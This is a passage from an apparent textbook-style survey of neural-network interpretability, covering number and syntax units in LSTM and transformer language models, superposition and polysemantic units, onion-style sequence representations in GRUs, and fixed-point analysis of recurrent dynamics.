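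The network processed the sentence without the unit, and the other 1,299 units could not make up for the loss. This is better evidence than anyone has for the sentiment neuron, which Donnelly and Roegiest removed only from activations that had already been recorded.

On the natural sentences from the 2016 paper, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent, but removing the singular unit had no comparable effect. Testing on only those sentences would therefore have missed the singular unit.

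### A number unit, word by word

Lakretz and colleagues set out what the gates of an ideal number unit should do, then compared this with what the gates of the two real units do. The singular unit behaves as follows when the network reads "the boy near the cars".

At "boy", the forget gate closes and the input gate opens. The cell loses its old content and takes on a negative value, which represents a singular subject in this unit. At "near", the forget gate is close to 1, so the cell keeps its value. The input gate is still closing at "near", but it is shut by "the" and stays shut at "cars", so the plural noun cannot overwrite the cell's value. The output gate has to be open at "cars" because the network predicts the verb from the hidden state at that word.

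The half-open input gate at "near" was the only departure from the ideal. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that it helps with compound nouns. In "taxi drivers", the second noun determines the number of the verb, so a unit that closed its input gate right after "taxi" would store the wrong value. The gate's late closing also fits the stored value, which is below −1 when the network predicts the verb. A single write to an empty cell cannot produce such a value, because the input gate and the candidate both have magnitudes below 1. The cell must have added something at a later word or kept a little of its earlier content.

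The singular unit stores a singular subject as a negative value. Its weights to singular verbs in the output layer are also negative, so the product is positive and raises the probability of those verbs. The plural unit likewise stores a plural subject as a negative value.

When the subject is plural, the singular unit's input gate stays shut and its cell stays near zero. Fixing the unit at zero therefore makes little difference in those sentences, which probably explains why each removal harmed only one kind of sentence.

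### A second code that lasts a few words

Removing any single unit did not much reduce accuracy on sentences like "the boy greets", or on sentences with one or two adverbs before the verb. Lakretz and colleagues suspected that several units carried the subject's number over short distances, so the others could compensate if one was removed. To test this, they trained a linear decoder on the cell states at the subject, using all units except 776 and 988. They then tested the decoder at each of the other words, using only sentences in which the attractor and the subject differed in number.

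They scored it by AUROC, a ranking score on which guessing gives 0.5. The score stayed fairly high up to the second "the" and then fell to about zero at the attractor.

A score this low means that the information is reversed rather than lost, as with the probes of Giulianelli and colleagues that fell below 50 per cent. In these sentences the attractor always has the opposite number to the subject, so a group of units that switches to the latest noun's number will reverse every answer. When Lakretz and colleagues repeated the test on units 776 and 988 separately, the score stayed high throughout.

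The two codes may also explain why the probes that Giulianelli and colleagues trained at the subject worked poorly at later words. A short-lived and a more lasting form of the number could both be present from the start, so the network may not need to convert one into the other. Many units carry the number at the subject, and nothing in training a probe there favours the two units that will keep it. A probe trained a few words later would have to rely more on units that still hold the number.

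Lakretz and colleagues identified ten short-range units in the second layer. Each one gave a decoding score above 0.9 at the subject and reversed when the second noun appeared, and its weights to singular and plural verbs fell into separate groups. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten. Removing all twelve number units also did more harm than removing random sets of twelve. They do not report the size of either drop, so it is unclear how much of the short-range code these units account for. But the two long-range units, 776 and 988, were still working when only the ten were removed, so even in a short sentence they did not fully replace the others.

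The long-range and short-range units sometimes seem to conflict. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the long-range units nearly always encoded the correct grammatical number, even in sentences where the network chose the wrong verb. They suggest that the short-range units, which by then encode the attractor's number, may outweigh the long-range units, but they did not measure how often this happens.

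### The unit that follows the clause

A number unit has to keep its input gate shut at "cars" but open it at the next subject. Since both words are nouns, the current word alone does not determine what the gate should do. Some other part of the state must indicate whether the verb is still to come.

Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that carry information about syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at each word. In "ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth climbs to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are". Depth normally increases with position in the sentence, so they sampled words to remove this link. They then fitted a regression that predicted depth from the hidden states of all the units together, and it accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in depth on new data.

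A few units had unusually large weights in the regression. The regression's penalty on squared weights favours an even spread, so it probably did not produce these large weights. Removing these units together also reduced accuracy in sentences with an attractor more than removing random sets of the same size, although the effect for a plural subject and a singular attractor was borderline (p = 0.052).

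Lakretz and colleagues found no pattern they could interpret in most of the units. An exception was unit 1150, whose cell value rises from the subject to the verb and drops sharply afterwards. This held whether the subject and verb were separated only by adverbs, by a phrase containing an attractor, or by a relative clause with its own verb.

The connections from unit 1150 to the number units fit this pattern. Its effect on the singular unit's forget gate is one term in a sum:

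$$f_t^{(988)} = \sigma\big(\dots + U^f_{988,1150}\; h_{t-1}^{(1150)}\big)$$

The weight from unit 1150 to the singular unit's forget gate, $U^f_{988,1150}$, is strongly positive, 11.2 standard deviations above the average of the compared connections. The weight to its input gate is strongly negative, 7.2 standard deviations below the average. For the plural unit, the corresponding weights are 8.1 above and 16.2 below. While unit 1150 is positive, it therefore pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0. For example, if both gates of a number unit would otherwise be at 0.5, a contribution of +4 to the forget gate and −4 to the input gate would move them to 0.98 and 0.02. After the verb, unit 1150 turns negative and pushes both gates the other way, so the number units can take in a new subject.

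The two number units also suppress each other. Each has positive weights to the other's input and forget gates. Both store their number as a negative value, so an active unit pushes the other's gates shut.

The account of unit 1150 rests on its activity and its weights. Lakretz and colleagues did not set it to a different value and measure the gates' response. In their first experiment, they removed each unit in turn, including 1150, and only 776 and 988 had an exceptional effect. If unit 1150 alone controlled the gates, removing it should have been about as harmful as removing a number unit. Other units presumably help, as the damage from removing the syntax units as a group also suggests.

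### What either approach alone would have missed

Removing single units would not have revealed the short-range code, because the network still handled agreement in sentences that depend on that code after losing any one unit. Nor did it identify unit 1150, which stood out only in a regression on the whole state.

Decoding alone would have shown that the network stores grammatical number, and that much of this information changes to match the most recent noun. But a decoder trained on the network's activity at the subject could have read number from any of a dozen units, so it would have given no reason to single out the two that the network needs for difficult sentences. Giulianelli and colleagues had probed the same model without finding those two units.

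### How far the pattern recurs

All of these details come from one trained network. Lakretz and colleagues say in a footnote that the key findings held for other English models with different starting weights and settings, but they give no figures. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) provide much more detail for Italian in *Exploring Processing of Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They studied a published model of the same size and trained 19 more that differed only in their random starting weights.

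In the published Italian model, the most important unit was number 815. Without it, accuracy fell from 94 to 75 per cent for a plural subject with a singular attractor, and from 98 to 95 per cent for a singular subject with a plural attractor. The unit handled both singular and plural subjects, taking negative values for singular and positive values for plural. Among the other models, some had a main unit of this kind and others had one that responded only to plural subjects. The published model also had ten short-range number units, as the English one did. The team did not look for syntax units in Italian because they lacked the resources.

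Removing a single unit did not bring accuracy down to chance in any of the 20 Italian models. The team therefore ranked each model's units by how much damage removing each one alone caused, then removed the top-ranked units together. For plural subjects with singular attractors, average accuracy fell below chance after they removed two units, and to about 10 per cent as they removed more.

A score of 10 per cent means that the models nearly always chose the singular verb. They seem to fall back on the singular when they have no information about the subject. A model with this default gets singular subjects right even if it has stored nothing about them, so the evidence that a small set of units stores the subject's number is strongest for plural subjects.

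The same procedure worked for grammatical gender, which had no such default. Removing three units reduced average accuracy to between 52 and 56 per cent when the nouns differed in gender. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) reports a similar concentration in a task other than agreement. In ten retrained copies of its model, only two to four units affected performance by more than 20 per cent when removed.

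So networks often have a small set of important units but seldom a single decisive one. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that gates may make such small sets more likely, and Radford and colleagues had made a similar guess about the sentiment neuron, but neither team tested the idea.

### Two subjects at once

If a network has only one or two units for carrying number over a distance, it should perform poorly when it has to store the number of two subjects at once. The 2020 study tested this prediction with Italian sentences equivalent to "the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids", where "girl" goes with "loves" and that pair sits between "son" and "avoids". For comparison, it used sentences such as "the son says that the friend next to the boy knows", in which the first agreement ends before the second begins.

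The published Italian model made almost no mistakes on the comparison sentences. Unit 815 returned to around zero after the first verb and then stored the number of the second subject. In the nested sentences, it stored the number of the first subject until the final verb, which left the inner subject to the short-range units, which switch when another noun appears.

The model's errors matched the prediction. When the two subjects differed in number, the model got the inner verb wrong more than half the time, usually by matching it to the outer subject. It did better than chance on the outer verb, even though that verb is further from its subject, and on the inner verb when nothing separated it from "girl". The 61 Italian speakers in a parallel experiment also had more trouble with the inner verb, but they stayed slightly above chance.

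This is an impressive use of a single-unit finding, because it predicted a failure that the model's good scores on simpler sentences gave no reason to expect. But networks can fail like this for other reasons. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested the English LSTM and four sizes of GPT-2, a transformer, on English versions of the nested sentences. The LSTM fell below chance on the inner verb in both cases where the inner subject differed in number from the other two nouns. All four GPT-2 models fell below chance in the case with a singular inner subject between two plural nouns. Nobody had identified number units in GPT-2, so the errors alone are not a sign that a network has them.

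A single unit can also hold the grammatical number of more than one noun at once. Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, trained recurrent networks on an artificial language with much deeper nesting than ordinary text. In one of their LSTMs, unit 23 carried the numbers of several nouns. Removing it reduced accuracy on some of the outer singular verbs to near or below chance, in sentences with two to five nested pairs.

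A single cell can record whether each of two nouns is singular or plural because its value is continuous, and four distinct levels would be enough. In the plots of unit 23, the curves for each noun's number separate shortly before the matching verb and overlap at other times. A plot of the unit against the number of one noun would show a clear difference at a few words and no clear pattern elsewhere. A local code, meaning one carried by a single unit, can therefore still be difficult to read. The extra capacity also had limits, since none of the six types of network tested could reliably handle deeper nesting than they had seen in training.

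### Syntax units in seven transformers

If gates do favour small sets of units, we might expect transformers to spread grammatical information more widely. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for syntax units in seven transformer language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights. They used sentence pairs covering 67 grammatical phenomena in English, including several kinds of agreement. Each pair has a correct sentence and a very similar incorrect one, and the model passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability.

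For each phenomenon, they took half of the pairs and recorded every unit's activation at the end of each sentence. They selected the 1 per cent of units whose activations differed most in size between correct and incorrect sentences, fixed them at zero, and measured accuracy on the other half of the pairs. The table gives the average drop in percentage points over all phenomena and models, along with the results of some variations.

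| Units removed | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, fixed at zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1%, fixed at zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 1%, fixed at the mean | 7.88 | 5.82 |
| 5%, fixed at zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |

In the main experiment, the selected units mattered over four times as much as random ones. The difference shrank when the team removed 5 per cent of the units, perhaps because losing that many damages a model whichever ones they are. It also shrank when the team replaced the removed units' values with a mean. This was not the gentler method described earlier, because by the team's description every removed unit got the same average, taken over all units, which could be far from normal for some of them.

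The models also differed widely. Removing the selected 1 per cent lowered the score by 20.91 points in Gemma but only 0.76 in DeepSeek, so the overall average does not describe any one model well.

The study's clearest result about agreement is that different kinds, such as between subject and verb or between "these" and "books", share more units with each other than with other phenomena. Different kinds of agreement had 15 to 23 per cent of their selected units in common, while agreement and other phenomena shared only 6 to 8 per cent. This suggests that the models have some units that are used for agreement in general, but it does not show how those units work.

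These effects are small for the number of units involved, compared with those in the LSTM. One per cent of a model's units came to between about 700 and 1,300, counting each coordinate separately at every layer. In the largest model, that is slightly more than all the units in the English LSTM, where removing one unit lowered performance by 44 points on sentences chosen to be difficult. The comparison is rough because the transformer figures are averages over many phenomena, most of them unrelated to agreement. The selection method could also miss units like 776 and 988, because it measured units only at the end of the sentence, when a unit that stores the subject's number until the verb may no longer be storing it.

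Kryvosheieva and colleagues point out that selecting the top units may miss information spread more widely through a model. They also looked only at individual units. If a transformer stores grammatical number along a direction that combines many units, as GPT-2 appears to do with sentiment, each of those units might show too small a difference to rank in the top 1 per cent.

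## Why is information spread over many units hard to read?

Distributed information is hard to read partly because a network can mix a signal over many units, so that none of them shows it clearly. A network can also hold several copies of the same signal, use one unit for several unrelated things, or store information in the size of a pattern rather than its direction. Each of these causes a different method to fail.

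### Two features mixed over two units

Suppose a network has to store two facts about a text. Let $a$ be +1 if the subject is singular and −1 if it is plural, and let $b$ be +1 inside a quotation and −1 outside. The network could give each fact its own unit, or it could store

$$h_1 = \frac{a + b}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad h_2 = \frac{a - b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

| $a$ | $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.41 | 0 |
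| +1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

When $h_1$ is 1.41 or −1.41, its sign gives both facts. When it is 0, the subject could be singular or plural. If the four combinations are equally common, $h_1$ leaves $a$ undecided in half the cases, and the best guess based on $h_1$ is right 75 per cent of the time. The same is true of $h_2$. Together, $h_1$ and $h_2$ give both facts exactly, since $a = (h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (h_1 - h_2)/\sqrt{2}$.

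A list of the inputs that activate $h_1$ most strongly would contain only singular subjects inside quotations. A reader would conclude that the unit detects that combination, even though the network may not use the combination for anything.

In their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this arrangement as a 45-degree rotation. The directions for $a$ and $b$ are still at right angles, so rotating the state back would give each fact its own unit again. With more features, each unit becomes less informative. If a network mixes 64 such features evenly over 64 units, the best guess about one feature from one unit is right only 55 per cent of the time, although all 64 units together still determine every feature exactly.

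Spreading information over many units doesn't make it harder for the network to use. The matrices $U$ compute weighted sums of units, so a later unit can receive $h_1 + h_2$ as easily as $h_1$.

### Why gates make single units special

If a network works equally well when information is mixed across its units, it is surprising that any unit is readable. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains when to expect readable units. In some vectors, such as the word embeddings that enter a network, the coordinates are arbitrary. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix $M$ and the weights that follow by $M^{-1}$ gives an identical model with completely different coordinates. A layer that applies a function such as tanh to each coordinate separately does not have this symmetry, so its own axes differ from other directions. Elhage and colleagues call this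 a *privileged basis*.

The gates of an LSTM also act on each unit separately. Suppose the network reads the end of a quotation and has to drop $b$ but keep $a$. If each fact has its own cell, a forget gate of 1 on the cell for $a$ and 0 on the cell for $b$ is enough. In the mixed version, with both facts at +1, the cells hold 1.41 and 0 and should change to 0.71 and 0.71. No forget gate can turn 0 into 0.71, so the network has to write that value through the input gate, which requires working out $a$ first.

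In general, for a rotation $R$ of the cell state,

$$R\,(f_t \odot c_{t-1}) = f_t \odot (R\,c_{t-1})$$

holds for every cell state only if all the units that $R$ mixes together have the same forget gate value. Mixing is therefore harmless for facts that the network always keeps and drops together, and awkward for facts with different lifetimes. This would explain why quotations, line length and the number of a distant subject turn up in single cells, and it gives some substance to the guess of Radford and of Lakretz that gates encourage such units. But Elhage and colleagues stress that a privileged basis only gives features a reason to line up with units, and that they often do not.

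### Ten copies of one signal

Redundancy makes it hard to detect a unit's role by removing it, even when every unit is easy to read. Suppose ten units all hold +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and the output layer adds them up. Removing any one changes little, as with the short-range number units of Lakretz and colleagues. For a singular subject, the total falls from 10 to 9, and the network still produces the right verb.

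Removing groups of units shows that the copies matter, but does not identify a unique group. If an attractor pushes the total 5.5 the other way, the network still works after losing any four of the ten copies, which leaves 6, but fails after losing any five. All 252 possible groups of five therefore pass the test of being necessary. A search that stops at the first such group will report five units, although the network uses ten.

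A comparison with random groups does not help much here. In a layer of 650 units, only about one in thirteen random sets of five units contains even a single copy, so the reported group will easily do more damage than the random sets. The comparison shows that these five units differ from typical units, but the other 251 groups would have passed it too.

Decoding can also mislead about which units the network uses. Suppose the output layer reads only two of the ten copies, and the other eight carry the signal only because they receive similar inputs. A probe can decode number perfectly from any of the 252 groups of five, but 56 of them contain neither of the units that the output layer reads. Similarly, the random groups that predicted sentiment well in Donnelly and Roegiest's experiment may or may not contain units that their network reads. One can estimate the size of the whole set by removing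 the units found so far and searching again until a new probe finds nothing. Identifying the copies that the network reads requires changing them while it runs.

### One unit, several meanings

Many units are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. Unit 221 in BERT, for example, responds to song meanings, dates and briefcases. Elhage and colleagues propose that this happens because networks represent more features than they have units. By a feature they mean, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, though they say they are not sure of any definition. With more features than units, the features' directions cannot all be at right angles, so they overlap, which is called *superposition*.

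For example, two units can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit rises for feature 1 and falls for features 2 and 3, while the second rises for feature 2 and falls for feature 3, so both are polysemantic. We can read a feature back by taking the dot product of the state with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero, as the ReLU function does.

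| Features on | Raw readings of 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The −0.5 in the second row is interference, because feature 1 also changes the readings of the other two features. ReLU removes it when only one feature is on. With two features on, each of their readings is half what it should be. With all three on, the directions cancel out and the state is the same as for an empty input, so no method of reading the state could distinguish the two inputs.

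How well features can share units depends on how often they occur together. If each of the three features is on 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more are on together in only about 1 per cent of the cases where any is on. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) separates the interference when one of two features is present from the interference when both are. The first grows in proportion to how common the features are, and the second with the square of that. Toy models seem to tolerate the first and avoid the second. Features that never occur at the same time, such as particular sequences of words, are therefore ideal for sharing units.

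Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off by training small networks to store five features of differing importance in only two dimensions. When the features were nearly always on, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was off 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

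So superposition can produce polysemantic units, but a polysemantic unit is not proof of superposition. In the mixing example, $h_1$ responds to both grammatical number and quotations, even though there are two units for two features and the features' directions do not overlap. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Lecomte and others on networks with more than enough units for their features, where random starting weights happened to put several features on one unit and the training penalties kept them there. A unit can also look polysemantic because nobody has recognised its single meaning. For example, a unit that marks the end of a stretch of text may respond to line breaks, full stops and closing brackets, which can seem unrelated.

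To prove that an LSTM with 512 units uses superposition, researchers would have to recover more than 512 features from its state. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from other causes.

### Reading overlapping features back

Overlap also interferes with ablation. In the three-feature example with only feature 2 on, removing the direction of feature 1 from the state by the formula given at the start lowers the reading of feature 2 from 1 to 0.75, even though feature 1 is absent. This happens because the state has a component of −0.5 along that direction. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) makes the general point that changing one overlapping feature inevitably disturbs others. A drop in performance after such an ablation may therefore come partly from features that the researcher did not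 mean to change.

Linear probes have a related weakness. Suppose a single unit holds $f_1 - f_2$, where each feature is 1 when present and 0 otherwise. The unit is +1 when only the first feature is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither or both are. Shi and colleagues calculate that if each feature is present 1 per cent of the time, a ReLU reading recovers 99 per cent of each feature's variance. The best linear reading recovers only 50 per cent, however rare the features are, because it cannot treat positive and negative values differently.

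A larger state can hold more readable features, but only if few are active at once. Among 10,000 directions in 512 dimensions, a classical bound requires some pair to overlap by at least 0.043, where 1 means identical directions. One overlap of that size is negligible, but twenty active features that each overlap the direction being read by 0.043, all with the same sign, would add 0.86 to the reading, nearly as much as the feature itself. Shi and colleagues review theory from 2026 showing that, for one fixed linear map to read every combination of up to $k$ active features, the number of units has to grow almost as fast as $k^2$. Methods that solve for a sparse set of active features on each input need a number roughly proportional to $k$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, doubling $k$ therefore requires about four times as many units for the linear map and twice as many for the sparse methods.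 These are guarantees for the worst combination, and typical inputs may be easier.

All of these results assume that the directions are known, but in a trained network nobody knows them, and even a perfect reconstruction of the state does not identify them. In the mixing example, every state has two non-zero values when described by $a$ and $b$, but only one when described by $h_1$ and $h_2$. A method that searches for the description with the fewest active features, as sparse autoencoders do, would therefore select $h_1$ and $h_2$, reconstruct every state exactly, and miss both grammatical number and quotations. It would fail because the method relies on features usually being off, and $a$ and $b$ are never off. Shi and colleagues report proofs that a search can recover the true directions, but each proof depends on assumptions of this kind, which are hard to check in a real network.

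Treating all overlap as noise may also be a mistake. Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which features that tend to occur together help reconstruct one another, and training arranges them in clusters or circles. Listing the features as separate directions would leave out those relations.

### Memory takes up room too

A recurrent network has to store earlier inputs as well as the current one, which adds to the crowding. In *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*, Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) studied small networks that had to repeat each input after a fixed delay. With a delay of three steps, the network must keep four versions of every feature distinct: the one that has just arrived, the one due to be output now, and the two in between.

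Much of their analysis concerns networks with only two units. The solutions tended to either keep a feature for the whole delay or drop it entirely. The networks had room for fewer features when the delay was longer. They kept five with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two, and one with a delay of three or more. If each feature is counted once for every age at which the network has to hold it, the totals are 5, 6 and 6 for delays of zero, one and two steps, and 4 for a delay of three.

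In the networks with a linear update, every step multiplies the state by the same matrix, so the direction that represents a stored item turns as the item gets older. The trained networks used this to keep waiting items pointed away from the direction that the output reads, and to bring each item into line with it when it came due. A ReLU at the output then removed the interference from the waiting items. A probe trained on items of one age would therefore read the wrong direction for the same items a step later. This may be another reason why Giulianelli and colleagues' probes transferred poorly between time steps. However, the networks were tiny, and Shi and colleagues report that only between 8 and 54 per cent of the trained models showed the geometries analysed.

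### Are directions easier for people to interpret?

Searching for directions is worthwhile only if people can understand them better than units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, tested this on a non-recurrent network that classifies photographs. They took 80 units from all depths of the network. For each unit, they collected the 300 images that activated it most and used a factorisation method to describe the network's activity on those images with ten directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

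Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or a direction, and nine that barely did. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The team recruited 560 people for three experiments and analysed the answers of the 393 who passed the attention checks. In the first experiment, people were right 83.5 per cent of the time for directions and 78.8 per cent for single units.

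Some trials were too easy because, if all the weakly activating images show monkeys, a person can reject a new picture of a monkey without understanding what the unit responds to. The second experiment therefore matched the kinds of object in the two sets of images as far as possible. The gap widened to 85.1 per cent for directions against 76.2 per cent for single units, but the change was not statistically significant. In the third experiment, which added synthetic images, the scores were 80.0 and 74.1 per cent. In all three experiments, the advantage of directions was larger in deeper layers.

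Colin and colleagues also set each unit or direction to zero on the images that activated it most. Removing a direction lowered the network's score for its chosen class more than removing a unit did, except in the earliest layers. Part of this difference is expected because removing a direction can change many units at once.

The benefit is consistent but modest, and single units did fairly well. The researchers call the task a loose proxy for interpretability, because people can match images that look alike without being able to say what they have in common. The experiments also did not test random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in random directions about as often as in units, so a random baseline would have shown how much of the score depends on choosing the directions well. It is unknown whether the result holds for an LSTM reading text.

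### Order stored as size

Mixing, redundancy and superposition all leave each feature with a direction, even if it is hard to find. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found recurrent networks in which some features have no direction. They trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. During repetition, each symbol the network produced became its next input. The networks had between 48 and 1,024 units. The smallest repeated 95 per cent of new sequences perfectly, the next smallest 97 per cent, and the rest almost all.

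After the last symbol, the hidden state has to contain the whole sequence. The team first supposed that each position had its own set of directions. To find them, they trained a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. They then copied the coordinates for some positions from the state for one sequence into the state for another. The test succeeded if the network then produced the second sequence with the symbols at exactly those positions replaced by the ones from the first.

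Their second idea was that the network stored overlapping pairs of neighbouring symbols. This would suit the task, because the network could look up the pair that begins with the symbol it has just produced and output its second symbol. The table gives the success rates of these two interventions and of a third that the team designed later.

| Intervention | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
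|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Directions for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scaled symbols ("onion") | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The largest networks have separate directions for each position, and those with 256 units have directions for pairs. In the two smallest, searches for both kinds of direction failed almost completely. The search method did not cause these failures, since the pair intervention succeeded 95 per cent of the time when the team trained 64-unit networks without feeding their outputs back to them.

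Plots of individual units' gates showed that, in a network with 1,024 units, different gates shut sharply at different positions, and each froze its unit's value at that moment. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the last.

Csordás and colleagues built a toy model of this in which every symbol enters at 0.4 times the scale of the one before. In a version with one unit and two symbols, A is +1 and B is −1, so the sequence ABA gives 1 − 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76. This is positive, so the first symbol is A. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.24, which is negative, so the second is B. Adding 0.4 back leaves 0.16, which is positive, so the third is A. This works because the later symbols can never outweigh an earlier one. The first symbol has size 1, while all those after it add up to less than 0.67 (0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064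 and so on).

| AAA | AAB | ABA | ABB | BAA | BAB | BBA | BBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 | 1.24 | 0.76 | 0.44 | −0.44 | −0.76 | −1.24 | −1.56 |

The single number determines the whole sequence, but no single cut-off separates the sequences whose second symbol is A from those whose second symbol is B, because the values for A lie in two bands, each with values for B below it. One can find the second symbol only after removing the first symbol's effect on the number.

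In the real networks, each symbol has a direction in the state, and its position in the sequence determines how far along that direction the network moves. Csordás and colleagues call this an *onion representation*, because reading it means peeling off one layer at a time. To change the symbol at position $j$, their third intervention adds the difference between the new symbol's vector and the old one's, at the scale for that position:

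$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\,\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b$$

The vectors $e$ and the scaling parameters $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are learned from data, and each unit has its own scaling. In the toy example, turning ABA into AAA means adding 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to 0.76, which gives 1.56, the expected value for AAA. In the 64-unit networks, the intervention succeeded 87 per cent of the time. With $\gamma$ and $\beta$ both fixed at 1, which removes the exponential change of scale, it succeeded only 21 per cent of the time.

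On the final states of the 64-unit networks, a linear probe that predicted all the symbols at once scored 1 per cent, and a probe with a hidden layer scored 4 per cent. A probe that removed each symbol before decoding the next scored 97 per cent. By the usual standards of probing, the first two results would mean that these networks did not store the sequence, yet they repeat it almost perfectly.

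The difference between the networks comes from their size. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, and a separate direction for each would be hard to fit in 64 dimensions. An onion representation needs only 30 directions, used at different scales.

The last row of the table shows that an account of a network can pass an intervention test without ruling out a different account, just as different groups of units can pass when a signal has many copies. The onion intervention works on the largest networks too, although they have separate directions for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that these networks also close their gates in order, so a set of scales that differ from unit to unit can imitate the gates.

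The paper gives a clear counterexample to the strong version of the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks represent every feature as a direction. One counterexample is enough to refute this version, but not the weaker claim that many features are directions, which the larger networks in the same experiment support. Elhage and colleagues had already allowed for other kinds of representation, but expected them to be inefficient in general.

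It is unclear how much onions matter outside this task. They suit a network that reads its memory back in a fixed order, but they cannot give access to an arbitrary item. The number of layers depends on numerical precision, although the networks worked with 16-bit numbers, perhaps because many units carried the same layers and their errors averaged out. Csordás and colleagues tested only GRUs, but they suspect that LSTMs would learn the same solution and see reasons why transformers and state-space models might. They also argue that large language models may be under similar pressure, because these models have far more features to store than dimensions to store them in.

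## Can the state be understood without naming its units?

Units, groups of units and directions are all parts of a state. One can also treat the whole state as a single point and study how the network's update rule moves it. Elman's plots showed the path the state took as the network processed particular sentences. The update rule also determines where the state would go from any other position, and where it would come to rest.

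### Where the state comes to rest

Let $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $F$ stands for all of the network's equations, including any gates. If the input stays at a constant value $x$, a *fixed point* is a state that the update leaves unchanged:

$$h^* = F(h^*, x)$$

A single unit that feeds back into itself with a weight of 2 and receives no input follows $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$. Its fixed points are 0, 0.96 and −0.96. If it starts at 0.1, it moves to 0.20, 0.38 and 0.64 and soon settles at 0.96. If it starts at −0.1, it settles at −0.96. The fixed point at 0 is unstable because nearby values move away from it. The unit can therefore store one bit for as long as nothing disturbs it.

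In a large network, one can find stable fixed points by running the network until it stops changing, but this misses the unstable ones. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, search for both kinds by minimising the squared speed of the state. For a network that updates in steps, this amounts to minimising

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(h, x) - h \rVert^2$$

They start the search many times, from states the network visits while doing its task. A state is a fixed point if $q$ is zero there, and a *slow point* if $q$ is tiny but not zero. The network drifts so little at a slow point that the difference from a fixed point may not matter before the task ends.

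Near a fixed point, a linear rule approximates the update well:

$$h_t - h^* \approx J\,(h_{t-1} - h^*), \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial h_j}$$

An eigenvector of $J$ is a pattern across the units that each step multiplies by a single number, its eigenvalue $\lambda$. After $k$ steps, a deviation along that pattern has changed by a factor of $\lambda^k$. Setting $|\lambda|^k = e^{-k/\tau}$ gives the memory time for a stable pattern:

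$$\tau = -\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}$$

This is the number of steps after which 37 per cent of the deviation is left. It is about 1.4 steps for an eigenvalue of 0.5 and 99.5 steps for 0.99. If $|\lambda|$ is above 1, the deviation grows and the fixed point is unstable.

These eigenvalues do not depend on which units carry the pattern. Changing the state's coordinates with an invertible matrix $M$ turns $J$ into $MJM^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues. One can therefore compare the dynamics of two networks without matching their units.

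### Eight memories in a thousand units

Sussillo and Barak tried the method on a network of 1,000 units with three inputs and three outputs. Each input occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse regardless of the other two inputs. The network therefore had to be able to store any of eight combinations of signs.

The search found 26 fixed points from 600 starting states. Eight were stable, one for each combination. Another 16 had a single unstable direction, and a state just off one of them settled into one of two memories. The remaining two had four unstable directions and no obvious use.

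To test whether the network used the unstable points to switch memories, Sussillo and Barak gradually raised the size of one pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the state passed closer to an unstable point, until it crossed the boundary between the memories and settled in the new one. This is stronger evidence than the map of fixed points alone because it shows the boundary affecting the state during the task.

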